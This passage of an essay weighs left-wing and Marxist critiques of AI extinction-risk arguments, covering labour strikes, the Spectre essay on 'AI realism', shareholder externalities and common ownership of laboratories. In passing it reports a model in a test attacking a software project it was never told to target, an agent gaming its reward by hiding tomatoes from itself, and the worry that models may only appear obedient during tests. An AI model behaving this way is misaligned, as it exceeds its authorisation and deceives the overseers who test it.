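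He points out that many people who want stronger precautions do not work for AI companies, including independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. This counts against Seymour's explanation. It is weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, since Bailey was warning about the banking system. But Phillips says one can think extinction unlikely and still expect far worse dangers than the sceptics admit.

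Politicians on the left had begun to act on the fear by then. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence development and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. The caption to the Jacobin essay calls for labour power and state regulation to form "a pincer movement" against AI's dangers.

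Few technical writers consider how labour power could matter here. People who train models can refuse to continue, and they may know about a problem months before any regulator does. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He could not stop a training run by himself, but a strike by most of a laboratory's engineers could. Their leverage would shrink if AI took over more of their research.

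### *Toward AI Realism*

*Toward AI Realism* (2024), published in the Marxist journal *Spectre*, looks for a position between those who expect AI to end life, those who expect it to save us and those who think it is nothing at all. An "AI realist" would learn how the models work, admit mistakes and measure AI's effects over months and years, not centuries. The essay mentions power-seeking only as a worry of "extreme critics", but it makes several points that support that worry, such as that engineers can build large neural networks without understanding them. It also accepts that error-prone models designed to act as agents could cause disasters.

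According to Spectre, capital has no interest in conscious machines and wants "obedient, cost-cutting, productive things". As evidence, it cites AI fighter pilots that beat human ones in simulated dogfights because they would risk their own destruction to win. A program rewarded for winning the fight has no reason to protect itself beyond what winning requires. This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, in which survival is a useful subgoal only for an agent that needs to exist later to reach its goal. Companies are now building agents for long projects, which more often need to keep existing to reach their goals.

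But people can want obedient machines without knowing how to make them. In June 2024 Spectre could reasonably say that models could not act reliably for their users without complicated sets of permissions. Twenty-five months later, in the British institute's test, a model attacked a real software project that nobody had told it to target. A realist who looks only a few years ahead would now have to consider power-seeking too.

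### Who sets the goals, and who profits?

Spectre makes a better objection to AI safety research. Safety researchers talk about teaching machines human values, but companies launch products "for profit, not for good", in an economy that the essay says devalues human flourishing. On this view, the technical arguments leave out who chooses the goals. A system could do exactly what its owner intends and still ruin everyone who works for a living. The phrase "what people want" in the fourth premise obscures the fact that people want different things and only a few of them choose a system's goals.

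Some of those few do not even aim to keep humanity in charge. Lovely quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Most developers would disagree with him, but the public does not choose which of them runs a laboratory.

Ownership also affects how much risk seems acceptable. Suppose a project would earn a company $100 billion but carries a 1% chance of a worldwide disaster. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $10 billion and the project looks very profitable to them. If the disaster would cost the world only one year's output, more than $100 trillion, the world's expected loss is over $1 trillion, more than ten times what the project earns. Economists of any school would call this an externality, a cost that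 falls on people outside the deal. The calculation applies best to disasters that shareholders would survive, since extinction would kill them too.

This reply gives reasons to believe two of the five premises and refutes none of them. It explains why firms would build dangerous systems and why nobody would stop them in time. A Marxist who makes this reply should therefore be more worried about AI than someone who thinks the companies are merely careless.

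### Would common ownership solve the problem?

If the public owned the laboratories, the people who bore the risk would also decide whether to take it. The laboratories could slow down without fear of bankruptcy, publish what went wrong and give up a profitable product. Rival states would still put pressure on them, as they did on the Soviet nuclear programme, unless other countries agreed to slow down too.

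The technical problem would remain, since the agent that hid the dry tomatoes from itself with a bucket would have done so for any owner. Planned economies had similar trouble with people. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tonnes. The factories had no shareholders, but they were meeting a target that differed from what the planners wanted.

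A democratic owner would have the additional task of getting millions of people to agree on what an AI system should do. Engineers would then have to train the system to do it. Open debate could make the instructions fairer, but it would not reveal whether the model had learned them or had only learned to look obedient during tests.

Even so, if common ownership halved Carlsmith's 80% chance of strong incentives to build powerful, goal-directed AI and left his other figures unchanged, his risk estimate would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. Alignment would be no easier, but with less pressure to build, the owners could more easily wait until somebody had worked out how to do it.
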